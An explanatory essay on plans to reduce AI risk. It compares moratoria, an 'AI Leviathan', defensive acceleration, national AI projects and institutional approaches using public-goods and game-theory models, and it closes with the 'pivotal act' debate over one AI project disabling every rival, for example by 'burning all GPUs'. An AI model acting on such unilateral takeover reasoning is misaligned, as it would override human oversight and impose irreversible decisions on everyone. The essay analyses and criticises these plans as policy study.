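# Lone decisive actors and institutional processes in plans to reduce AI risk

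## What a theory of victory is, and who is supposed to act in it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a theory of victory describes an end state in which AI no longer threatens catastrophe and a plausible path to it. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many such theories, and they disagree about how fast AI will improve, how hard it will be to control, and who has to act. Some plans rely on a single party, such as one AI project or government, getting so far ahead that it can decide the outcome for everyone. Others rely on laws, inspections and treaties that many institutions maintain for decades.

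Most of the plans start from a similar picture of the danger. Frontier companies train the most capable AI models, and Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are explicitly trying to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. A further step would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, think the field is on course to build superintelligence without any robust way to steer it, and that human extinction is the likely result. They also list misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian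 regime as possible catastrophes. A plan that removes one of these dangers can make another worse.

A company that stops AI development on its own gives up income, staff and influence but does little for safety, because its rivals carry on. Governments are in the same position, with military power at stake. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. The paper recommends the treaty anyway, on the ground that a race would be worse. That judgement depends heavily on how likely one thinks loss of control is, and an official who thinks it very unlikely could refuse the treaty because of those same drawbacks.

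### A phrase from nuclear strategy

"Theory of victory" is a military term. American nuclear planning in the 1970s relied on assured destruction, the threat to annihilate any attacker. Colin Gray (1979) argued in *Nuclear Strategy* that if the threat failed, the president would have to choose between surrendering and fighting on without a clear strategy. Gray also argued that planners with no idea of how a war should end have no grounds for preferring one set of weapons to another. The next year, Gray and Keith Payne went further in an article called "Victory Is Possible". Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* recounts that the Nixon administration had by then settled for "sufficiency" instead of victory. Many critics found the idea of winning a nuclear war absurd.

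Later military writers used the phrase more broadly. Bartholomees, in *Theory of Victory* (2008), complained that the United States tended to win its wars but fail to secure the peace afterward, and blamed this partly on the lack of any theory of what winning is. The account most relevant to AI is Brad Roberts's *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020). War colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends, ways and means, but Roberts points out that a planner can match all three without explaining why the means should bring about the ends. The theory of victory is that causal argument. If planners leave it unstated, nobody can test it, and it may turn out to be wishful thinking about what the other side will do. Roberts's shorter essay, *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, defines it as a set of propositions about how and why one side's behaviour will affect the other's.

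By late 2022, the phrase had reached AI governance. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people with knowledge of the field, of whom 107 replied. It asked each for a "theory of victory", meaning the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI with good and lasting results. Roberts had chosen "victory" over the milder "success" because the problem at hand required defeating an adversary. AI risk has no adversary of that kind, unless one counts a rival state or the AI itself. A theory of victory for AI still describes an end state and argues how to reach it, but the word "victory" also unhelpfully suggests a day on which somebody wins, which fits a single decisive act better than decades of inspections.

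In *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Katzke and Bullock (2024) set three criteria for a theory of victory. It must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major company to stop voluntarily and at once. It must guide action, which rules out hoping for a technical barrier. It should also hold up under different assumptions about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment, so a good theory will probably be a set of conditional plans.

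Katzke and Bullock require an end state in which the risk is negligible, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, and people remain free to change course. They reject the view that managing AI risk is a continual job in which some danger always remains, because any steady risk adds up. They are right about steady risks, since a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year makes a catastrophe 63 per cent likely within a century. But the lower end of their own standard still allows considerable risk. An expected time to failure of 500 years means a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, or 18 per cent in every century. Their argument also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. A process that keeps reducing the risk can be safer in the long run than a fixed end state with a small constant risk. If institutions start at 1 per cent a year and halve the risk every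 decade, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is about 18 per cent.

### Moratorium, Leviathan and defence

Katzke and Bullock describe three theories of victory without choosing between them. One is a moratorium, in which states agree to prevent AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely, mainly by controlling access to the computing power needed for training. While the moratorium holds, nobody builds the dangerous systems, and humanity can lift it later if safeguards improve. A moratorium would be hard to achieve and maintain because every capable party has a reason to continue development. The precedents are mixed. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have largely worked since the Cold War, with North Korea as the exception, but disarmament has been less successful.

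The "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, with the power to stop anyone else from building advanced AI. The first developer might create it alone, or several parties might set it up by agreement. It would solve the problem of enforcing a moratorium. But it would be very hard to undo if its builders made a mistake, and if they kept some control over it, malicious or foolish people could seize that control.

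Katzke and Bullock propose giving up on the Leviathan if the first such system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. This rule compares one option's chance of failure with the other's chance of success, when it should compare their chances of success. Suppose the first system has a 40 per cent chance of pursuing bad goals and a moratorium has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. Under the rule, we would give up on the Leviathan, even though on these numbers it has a 60 per cent chance of working, twice the moratorium's. An estimate of the Leviathan's chance of success must also account for everything else that could go wrong, such as the wrong people controlling it.

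Barnett and Scher's remaining theory is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and companies would use AI to speed up protective technology, for example in cybersecurity and against biological attack, and hold back technology that favours attackers, until defence is permanently ahead. Governments could pay for the research, reward firms that do it and prohibit the worst offensive tools. Private firms have little reason to choose their products this way, and it is often unclear in advance which side a technology will help. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. If the plan also needs states to slow down offensive AI together, it faces the same obstacles as a moratorium.

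The same literature often uses a second, overlapping division, in which the options are a global moratorium, cooperative development and strategic advantage. In cooperative development, regulation and partnerships between states and companies keep trustworthy developers ahead and spread defensive AI through society. Its core idea is defensive acceleration. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to a dominant position. This resembles the Leviathan, but built by a state. The harder alignment is, the stronger the case for a moratorium, since winning a race to an uncontrollable system helps nobody. Short timelines with fairly easy alignment favour strategic advantage, and long timelines favour cooperation. The order of attempts also matters, because a state that has tried cooperation can still decide to race,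 but one that has been racing will struggle to convince its rivals that it has stopped.

### From one actor to many

These labels don't show whose failure would make a plan fail, and neither do more detailed classifications. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, distinguishes nine visions, which differ in the role of government, the centralisation of AI development and the relations between states. But one plan may depend entirely on a government, while another may use it as one of many inspectors. A cruder test can show this difference by checking whether the plan would still work without a given party.

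A plan relies on a decisive actor if one person, company, government or AI project has to produce most of the safety through its own actions, so the plan fails if that party does. A plan relies on an institutional process if many bodies make rules, inspect, enforce and correct mistakes over time, and the plan survives the loss of any one of them. Many plans fall somewhere between the two.

The plan that Barnett and Scher call the US National Project is near one end. In it, the American government races to develop advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. If the project loses its lead or builds a misaligned system, nothing else in the plan makes up for it. (The pivotal act, a single large act by which one AI project ends the danger from all the others, is even closer to that end.) Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* proposes a "network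 of networks", which is near the other end. Its premise is that no one government or body has the capacity to govern AI without coalitions that include industry, philanthropy, civil society and universities. The rest of the network can continue when one member drops out, but a network that doesn't depend on any one member may also be too weak to make a frontier company stop.

Plan A falls between plans that rely on a lone decisive actor and plans that rely on institutions. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a story. In that story, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. Axios's *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence down until the world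 is ready, but do not think they can hold it off permanently. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal, in which both countries regulate frontier AI jointly so that each can take its time without fearing that the other is cutting corners. The plan needs both governments, so either can make it fail. Below the level of governments, it looks institutional, since the deal could survive the failure of a particular company or inspector.

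A world can have many actors and still lack an institutional process. Barnett and Scher compared four scenarios, including a "light-touch" world much like the present one, in which private companies compete under little regulation. That world has no decisive actor and hardly any institutional process. They rated the danger in each scenario as follows.

| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
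|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt, with the means to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| States deter one another by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who favour the halt. They describe the danger within each scenario, so the difficulty of bringing about a halt is listed as a drawback but does not lower its rating.

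### Six questions for any plan

Whoever has to act, a plan needs good answers to the same questions:

1. Can the actor do it?
2. Does it judge correctly?
3. Will it use the power well?
4. Will others comply?
5. Is there time?
6. Will the result last?

They affect some plans more than others, and the early ones are severe for the US National Project. The project has to build advanced AI, align it, and then convert its lead into a decisive advantage over other states. That last step is a separate task, because a better model does not disarm anyone by itself. A project that can do all this may still misjudge when to stop. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how a national project could recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous, and people who have staked years of work on winning are badly placed to notice. Barnett and Scher also count authoritarian power grabs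 among the hazards. Success makes this hazard worse, because the more completely the project wins, the fewer people remain who could correct it.

Both a national project and a treaty depend on what rival states do. A national project can go ahead without their consent, but it depends on them not sabotaging it or going to war, while a treaty depends on them keeping their word. Katzke and Bullock point out that states that built nuclear weapons had no reason to fear losing control of them, whereas a state that expects to lose control of its AI has a selfish reason not to build it. This could help a treaty, but how much depends on what governments believe about alignment, and they may disagree.

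Time poses the most difficulty for plans that rely on institutions. Barnett and Scher think the research needed before AI development could safely resume might take decades, and a halt would have to stay in force throughout. They propose building an "off switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and deciding later whether to use it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly but more mildly argues that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while they build up their capacity to act. Both proposals would shorten the delay between a decision to act and its effect, but neither amounts to an end state.

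Readers pressed Plan A hardest on whether its treaty would last. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objected that researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling the giant data centres would then not be enough. The commenter wanted restrictions on publishing such research. One of the plan's authors replied that these would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, and another reader replied that the two governments could still run the algorithm in secret from each other. Another participant understood the plan to be based on the assumption that the treaty will eventually fall apart, with the slowdown valuable for the alignment research it allows in the meantime. On that reading, the treaty has to hold only until alignment is good enough, and nobody can yet say when that will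 be.

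## When one actor is enough and when every actor counts

Problems differ in whether one capable party can solve them for everyone or every party has to do its part. Economists study this difference in public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. In the standard case, the amount of the good depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) uses greenhouse gases as the example, because one country's cuts achieve little if the others go on polluting. In the early 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other cases. In one, the best-shot problem, only the largest effort counts. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, for example, one successful interception protects everybody.

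In a weakest-link problem, only the smallest effort counts. Hirshleifer's example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast, and the sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dyke.

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied these ideas to countries. In a review, Anomaly (2009) describes a spectrum from goods one country can supply alone, such as asteroid defence, to goods that need every country, such as the eradication of polio. Barrett also includes mutual restraint, which covers goods that exist only while countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. AI Impacts (2016) applied the scheme to superintelligence. The technical problem of controlling it, taken alone, needs only a single best effort, but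 keeping governments from racing to capture its benefits needs mutual restraint. The two problems are connected because an alignment method discovered by one laboratory protects the world only if every developer capable of building superintelligence uses it, including those it would slow down.

In best-shot problems, everyone can wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride most in best-shot games and least in weakest-link games, and their experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this. In a weakest-link problem like Anarchia's, anyone who skimps on a dyke floods their own house too. But Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that in such problems, the party with the least to gain from safety relative to its costs sets the level of safety for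 everyone. Adding parties makes the system less reliable, because it raises the chance that one of them has unusually high costs of taking care.

In Varian's analysis, a law that makes a party pay for any failure, however careful the party was, does not generally produce the right effort in a weakest-link problem. A law can produce it by setting a standard of due care and making only those who fall below it pay. This favours minimum safety standards for every AI developer. Because no court could collect damages after human extinction, a regulator would have to penalise carelessness before any disaster.

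Brooks objects that the dykes are a poor example of a weakest-link problem, because a resident of Anarchia could build a dyke around their own land and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. Some dangers from AI allow similar local protection. A country can secure its own computer networks against AI-assisted hackers, and defensive acceleration is largely a plan to build protections of this kind. But nobody has proposed a convincing local protection against a superintelligence that has escaped control.

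### Five developers

Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 per cent, so the total risk is 22.6 per cent. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the total risk falls only to 18.5 per cent, because the other four are as dangerous as before. If all five halve their risk, the total risk falls to 11.9 per cent.

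The comparison shows how little one company can reduce the total risk by eliminating its own. It does not show that spreading effort is more efficient, because halving the risk at every company takes more improvement in total. A careful company can achieve even less if the developers are unequal. With four at 1 per cent and one at 20 per cent, the total risk is 23.2 per cent. Eliminating the risk at one of the careful four lowers the total to 22.4 per cent, whereas halving the risk at the reckless one lowers it to 13.5 per cent.

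A plan to suppress every rival is meant to turn this weakest-link problem into a best-shot one. The pivotal act would do this through one AI project, and the US National Project through a government. If either succeeded, only one developer would remain, and on the first set of numbers the total risk would be that developer's own 5 per cent. But 5 per cent is probably too low for a project that has to hurry to get ahead and then needs AI powerful enough to stop everyone else. The plan improves on five unregulated developers only if the lone developer's risk, including any risk the suppression adds, stays below 22.6 per cent, and on a regime that halves everyone's risk only if it stays below 11.9 per cent. Both comparisons assume that the suppression works. A failed attempt could leave five developers racing, with more reason to fear one another.

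### When any one party can act

Several projects might consider such an attempt, and each would have to judge for itself whether it would do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that leaving the decision to each actor can go wrong even if everyone means well. They imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth expects more good than harm and sprays, so the planet cools. A real example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Many other people could have brought in rabbits but had not.

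In their model, an act has a true value that nobody can observe. Each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each party approves the act if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A party wrongly approves if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability *q* of about 16 per cent. The chance that all of *N* independent parties correctly reject the act is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. This is about 50 per cent with four parties and 58 per cent with five. No party is biased towards acting, but the act goes ahead if even the most optimistic party alone approves it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the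 item's value.

The result depends on how many parties have to agree. The table compares four rules for the harmful act and for a beneficial act of equal size, with a true value of +1.

| Who decides | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

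Majority rule makes few errors of either kind. Requiring unanimity stops almost all harmful proposals but blocks good ones more than half the time. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, unanimity is better than a majority only when wrongly acting is more than about 18 times as bad as wrongly holding back. A ratio that high is easy to believe for a decision to build superintelligence, where wrongly acting could cause extinction, but not for most decisions.

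The bottom row of the table also shows a weakness of treaties. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any party can block an initiative, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution or one signatory fails to ratify a treaty. If a halt to AI development needs the consent of five governments, it goes ahead only if the government with the lowest opinion of it agrees. On these numbers, the halt would fail 58 per cent of the time even if it were a good idea and all five governments wanted only the common good. So a plan that relies on institutions needs voting rules that let it proceed despite a mistaken refusal, and it must still restrain any country that stays outside.

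### What shared errors do

These figures assume that the parties err independently. AI developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and often rely on the same tests, so one misleading test could lead them all to make the same mistake. If half the variance in each party's error comes from a source that all five share, the harmful act goes ahead in 41 per cent of cases when any one party may act, 11 per cent when a majority decides and 1.5 per cent when all five must agree. The curse is milder than with independent errors, but the harmful act goes ahead more than three times as often under majority rule and about 150 times as often under unanimity. If the errors are entirely shared, it goes ahead in 16 per cent of cases under every rule, the same as with a single decider.

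Bostrom and colleagues likewise note that a vote reduces bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent. Layered safeguards have the same limitation. The five developers' total risk would be lower if they shared a flaw. If that flaw were certain to ruin all of them or none, the total would be 5 per cent instead of 22.6, but making only one of them safe would not reduce it.

### Deferring to others

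The simplest remedy for the curse is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This sometimes settles the disagreement, but it fails if the information is dangerous to spread or if people who have seen all the same facts still disagree.

A party can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than their own estimate, because winning would suggest that the estimate was too high. Someone about to act alone can similarly ask what they would believe if they learned that everyone else had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the true values of possible acts also follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four parties only if it exceeds 1. For the harmful act above,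 the higher threshold reduces the chance that at least one of four parties goes ahead from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent, but it raises the chance that nobody carries out the good act from 0.06 per cent to 6 per cent. The calculation requires a guess at how many others could act, and few people reason this way under pressure.

Bostrom and colleagues' third remedy, "comply in action, defy in thought", changes parties' conduct but not their beliefs. Parties can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, although the error rate would return to the 16 per cent of a single decider. Laws work less well across borders, because if every developer obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides and the curse reappears among countries.

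The main objection to deference comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that following their principle in the past would have made the world better. For example, most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks who did damage less well than those who turned out to be right, and that the past may have had too much conformity for other reasons. A vote that included the wider public might also have supported Ellsberg. The historical record is a weak guide to AI in any case, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

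A second difficulty is deciding who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting the vote to those able to act leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among frontier companies on whether to build superintelligence would have this defect, since all the voters would be companies that had chosen to work on the most capable AI. A party may also want a vote but intend to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding that party seems fair and might encourage others to comply, but it does not stop the project.

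### When a self-interested state would stop

The parties in the unilateralist's curse all want the common good, but states also want to win. The usual argument against a moratorium is that racing is each state's best choice whatever its rivals do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development has this structure and is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the milder claim that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow them down, particularly if they think others are not adopting them.

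Whether racing is the best choice depends on what a state stands to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models this choice. Two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, and *C* can be much larger than 1.

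A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in capability and on a number σ. When σ is small, a slight advantage in capability or speed nearly decides the race. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^*B*, where *B* is the 15 per cent risk divided by σ. If two states are equally capable, σ is 0.1 and only one of them races, that state wins 82 per cent of the time.

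Four strategic worlds follow from these assumptions:

- **Preemption.** Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each state will pause if the other does, but will race if the other races, so the outcome depends on what each expects.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause out of self-interest.
- **Subversion.** The leading state pauses, and the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

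For equal rivals, a state responds to a pause by pausing if *C* is greater than (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^−*B*)/2 − 1. It pauses even against a racing rival if *C* is greater than (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^*B* − 1)/2 − 1. The table applies these formulas to several cases, and its last two rows use risks other than 15 per cent.

| Assumptions, for equal rivals | Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* exceeds | Pauses even if the rival races, when *C* exceeds |
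|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, racing risk 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2, racing risk 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1, racing risk 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, racing risk 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, racing risk 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the first row, the states are in Preemption if *C* is below 1.6, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. A state would stop regardless of its rival only if a catastrophe were at least about nine times as bad as a safe win is good, with both measured against losing the race. A government that expects human extinction may well put *C* far higher, while one that sees defeat by its rival as almost as bad as extinction will put it near zero. The argument that racing is always best therefore fails in general, but we cannot use the model to determine which case we are in.

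Subversion requires a gap between the states. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, and the other assumptions are as in the first row, it pauses whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The rival pauses in return only if *C* exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the rival can take advantage of the leader's pause by continuing.

Doubling σ reduces the threshold for stopping alone from 8.9 to 2.2, a larger effect than cutting the winner's advantage by almost a third. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a moratorium. But in their equations, one of the two states always wins, even if both pause. So σ measures how much the race depends on luck, and the pause resembles slow, careful development more than a lasting ban.

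The last two rows of the table show a surprising result. If racing becomes more dangerous, a state becomes more willing to pause together with its rival but much less willing to pause alone. This happens because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so a riskier race is also a faster one. If the speed gain stays at its original level and only the risk doubles to 30 per cent, the threshold for stopping alone falls from 8.9 to 3.1. Danger and speed are separate facts about the technology, and the model's main result changes greatly when they vary independently.

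This also weakens the evidence that a moratorium is getting closer. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. These show growing concern, but not whether people now think a catastrophe is more likely or think it would be worse, and in the model those two changes can push a state in opposite directions.

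Real developers can also watch one another and adjust, which a model with a single choice leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, and it would end both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In pacing, a leading firm that has gone far enough ahead waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either can happen, much as in the Trust world. Higher risk favours restraint in this model because it brings no extra speed. Faster safety research also favours restraint, though at low enough risk the firms may still race however fast the research advances. Pacing is harder to sustain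 if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that stops pacing can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

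## The pivotal act: one AI project stops all the others

A developer that could stop all its rivals would not have to trust them to slow down. Some researchers concluded that the first project to build a safe and very capable AI should use it to stop all the others, which they called a pivotal act. The plan treats AI safety as a best-shot problem, where the outcome depends on the single best effort, and leaves the judgement and the power with one group. Most of the argument about it took place in 2022, on web forums where AI safety researchers post essays.

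### What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work. It defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference over the same timescale. "Pivotal" at first covered both, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for events that guarantee a good outcome or make one much more likely.

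Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people should take care not to stretch it. He expected that researchers would argue their work was still relevant somehow when it turned out to matter less than they had hoped. In one of his examples, a funder worried that advanced AI might wipe out humanity offers grants for AI safety. An applicant proposes a paper on unemployed truck drivers, which is much easier to finish, and argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link might hold, but growth and hostility have so many other causes that the effect on humanity's survival is tiny. Many strained claims that an action is pivotal similarly rely on the action adding a little to some large pool of good things.

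The entry's main positive example is an act that gains time for alignment research. An AI can build advanced machinery, but its makers have prevented it from modelling human minds in detail. It builds a device that scans brains and runs them as software. The AI's operators copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them about 27 years to work on alignment for every day that passes outside. They might still fail, so the act does not save the world by itself. It counts as pivotal, even though it stops no rival, because the same fifty people would otherwise be racing everyone else at ordinary speed, with no time to check their work.

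Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. A card that changed the aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal, and dealing 1 per cent more slowly would hardly matter. By this standard, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis is pivotal. Yudkowsky considers a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies only a borderline case.

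Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) complains that people had stretched the term to cover anything that would delay artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human mind) by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan will secure a good outcome within those six years. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until the alignment problem is solved.

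### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (June 2022) lists reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Several of these reasons together form an argument that somebody will have to carry out a pivotal act, in the narrower sense of stopping all other dangerous projects. MIRI later published its own edition of the essay, which keeps this argument.

The argument for a pivotal act begins with a time limit. GPUs, the chips that AI developers use for training, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the strongest developers all hold back, they only delay when a weaker one gains that ability. The one exception he allows is a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

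A safe AI at one company does not stop other companies from building dangerous ones. Anyone can make a system safe by making it weak. Yudkowsky says a sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory, his standard example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later. He thinks persuasion is too weak for the same reason. Someone could have a language model post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, and public debate might improve, but Facebook would carry on. If Facebook did stop, some open-source group might do the same damage a year later.

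In this plan, the first project with AGI has to use it, while few others have one, to do something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he does not advocate. He thought every real candidate was too far outside what people will discuss in public, so he picked a stand-in that slightly overstates how much power the task would take. He mainly uses it to test alignment proposals, asking whether they would work on an AI capable of such an act. He thinks many fail because the AI they describe either could not do it or would no longer be easy to align if it could.

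Yudkowsky argues that no AI could be strong enough to stop all other AI projects yet too weak to be dangerous. If the task were within human abilities, people could do it now without waiting for AI. They cannot, because opponents of about equal ability do not want them to succeed. The task therefore requires a system that can do things its builders could not have worked out. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its design keeps it from melting down. The builders also could not practise, because everyone would notice a failed attempt.

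Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is correspondingly low. He would accept an AGI that carried out the task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense only if doing nothing is more dangerous. With five independent developers, as in the earlier example, the total risk reaches 50 per cent when each has a risk of about 13 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks the risk from a single unaligned AGI is close to certainty, so he readily accepts the gamble. Someone who puts each developer's risk at 5 per cent would estimate the total at 22.6 per cent, and should refuse a 50 per cent gamble if the two disasters are about equally bad.

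### What the intention does to a laboratory

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticized the plan two months before "AGI Ruin" appeared. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) responds to a shorter version of the argument, which he had heard from dozens of people. Some were joking, but at least a dozen still endorsed it when he pressed them. The argument was that AGI could cause human extinction, that a safe first project would not prevent a later unsafe one, and that the first project should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the first two claims, with one change of wording, but rejects the conclusion.

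Critch argues that the harm begins years before anyone acts. A laboratory with this plan needs staff who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with such people. As the laboratory grows, its members no longer all know one another, and they start to see a new colleague with ordinary doubts as someone who might betray the plan. If the team does obtain a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Employees who leave also spread news of the plan. Rival companies then have to fear an attack on their property as well as defeat in the market, so they take more risks to build a powerful system first. Critch later added that a chief executive might worry about employing developers who would break laws and cross borders for the greater good, because they might one day decide that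 the company itself is in the way and leave with its AI on a thumb drive.

These are predictions, and Critch does not describe any laboratory that went wrong in this way. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the philosophy, so nobody had tested his forecast on them. The predictions also do not show that a pivotal act is unnecessary, since a plan can damage the institution that adopts it and still be the only plan available. But they do affect whether the act is worth trying. If the intention makes the lone project rasher and its rivals more desperate, a calculation that assumes calm developers will underestimate the danger.

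One commenter on Critch's later post thought that a company's intention to carry out a pivotal act hardly matters. The commenter argued that a company with an aligned AGI would ask it for advice, and the AGI would talk the company out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Rivals can foresee this, so the company's earlier attitude should not frighten them. But the hiring, the distrust and the haste all come before the AGI exists to give advice, and rivals cannot know that it will be aligned.

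### The option of convincing outsiders

Critch also objects to the argument's logic, which moves from "the first group must not allow other projects to continue" to "the first group must destroy them". Critch would replace "the group" with "the world". On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop abilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company does not have to do all the work or make every judgement itself.

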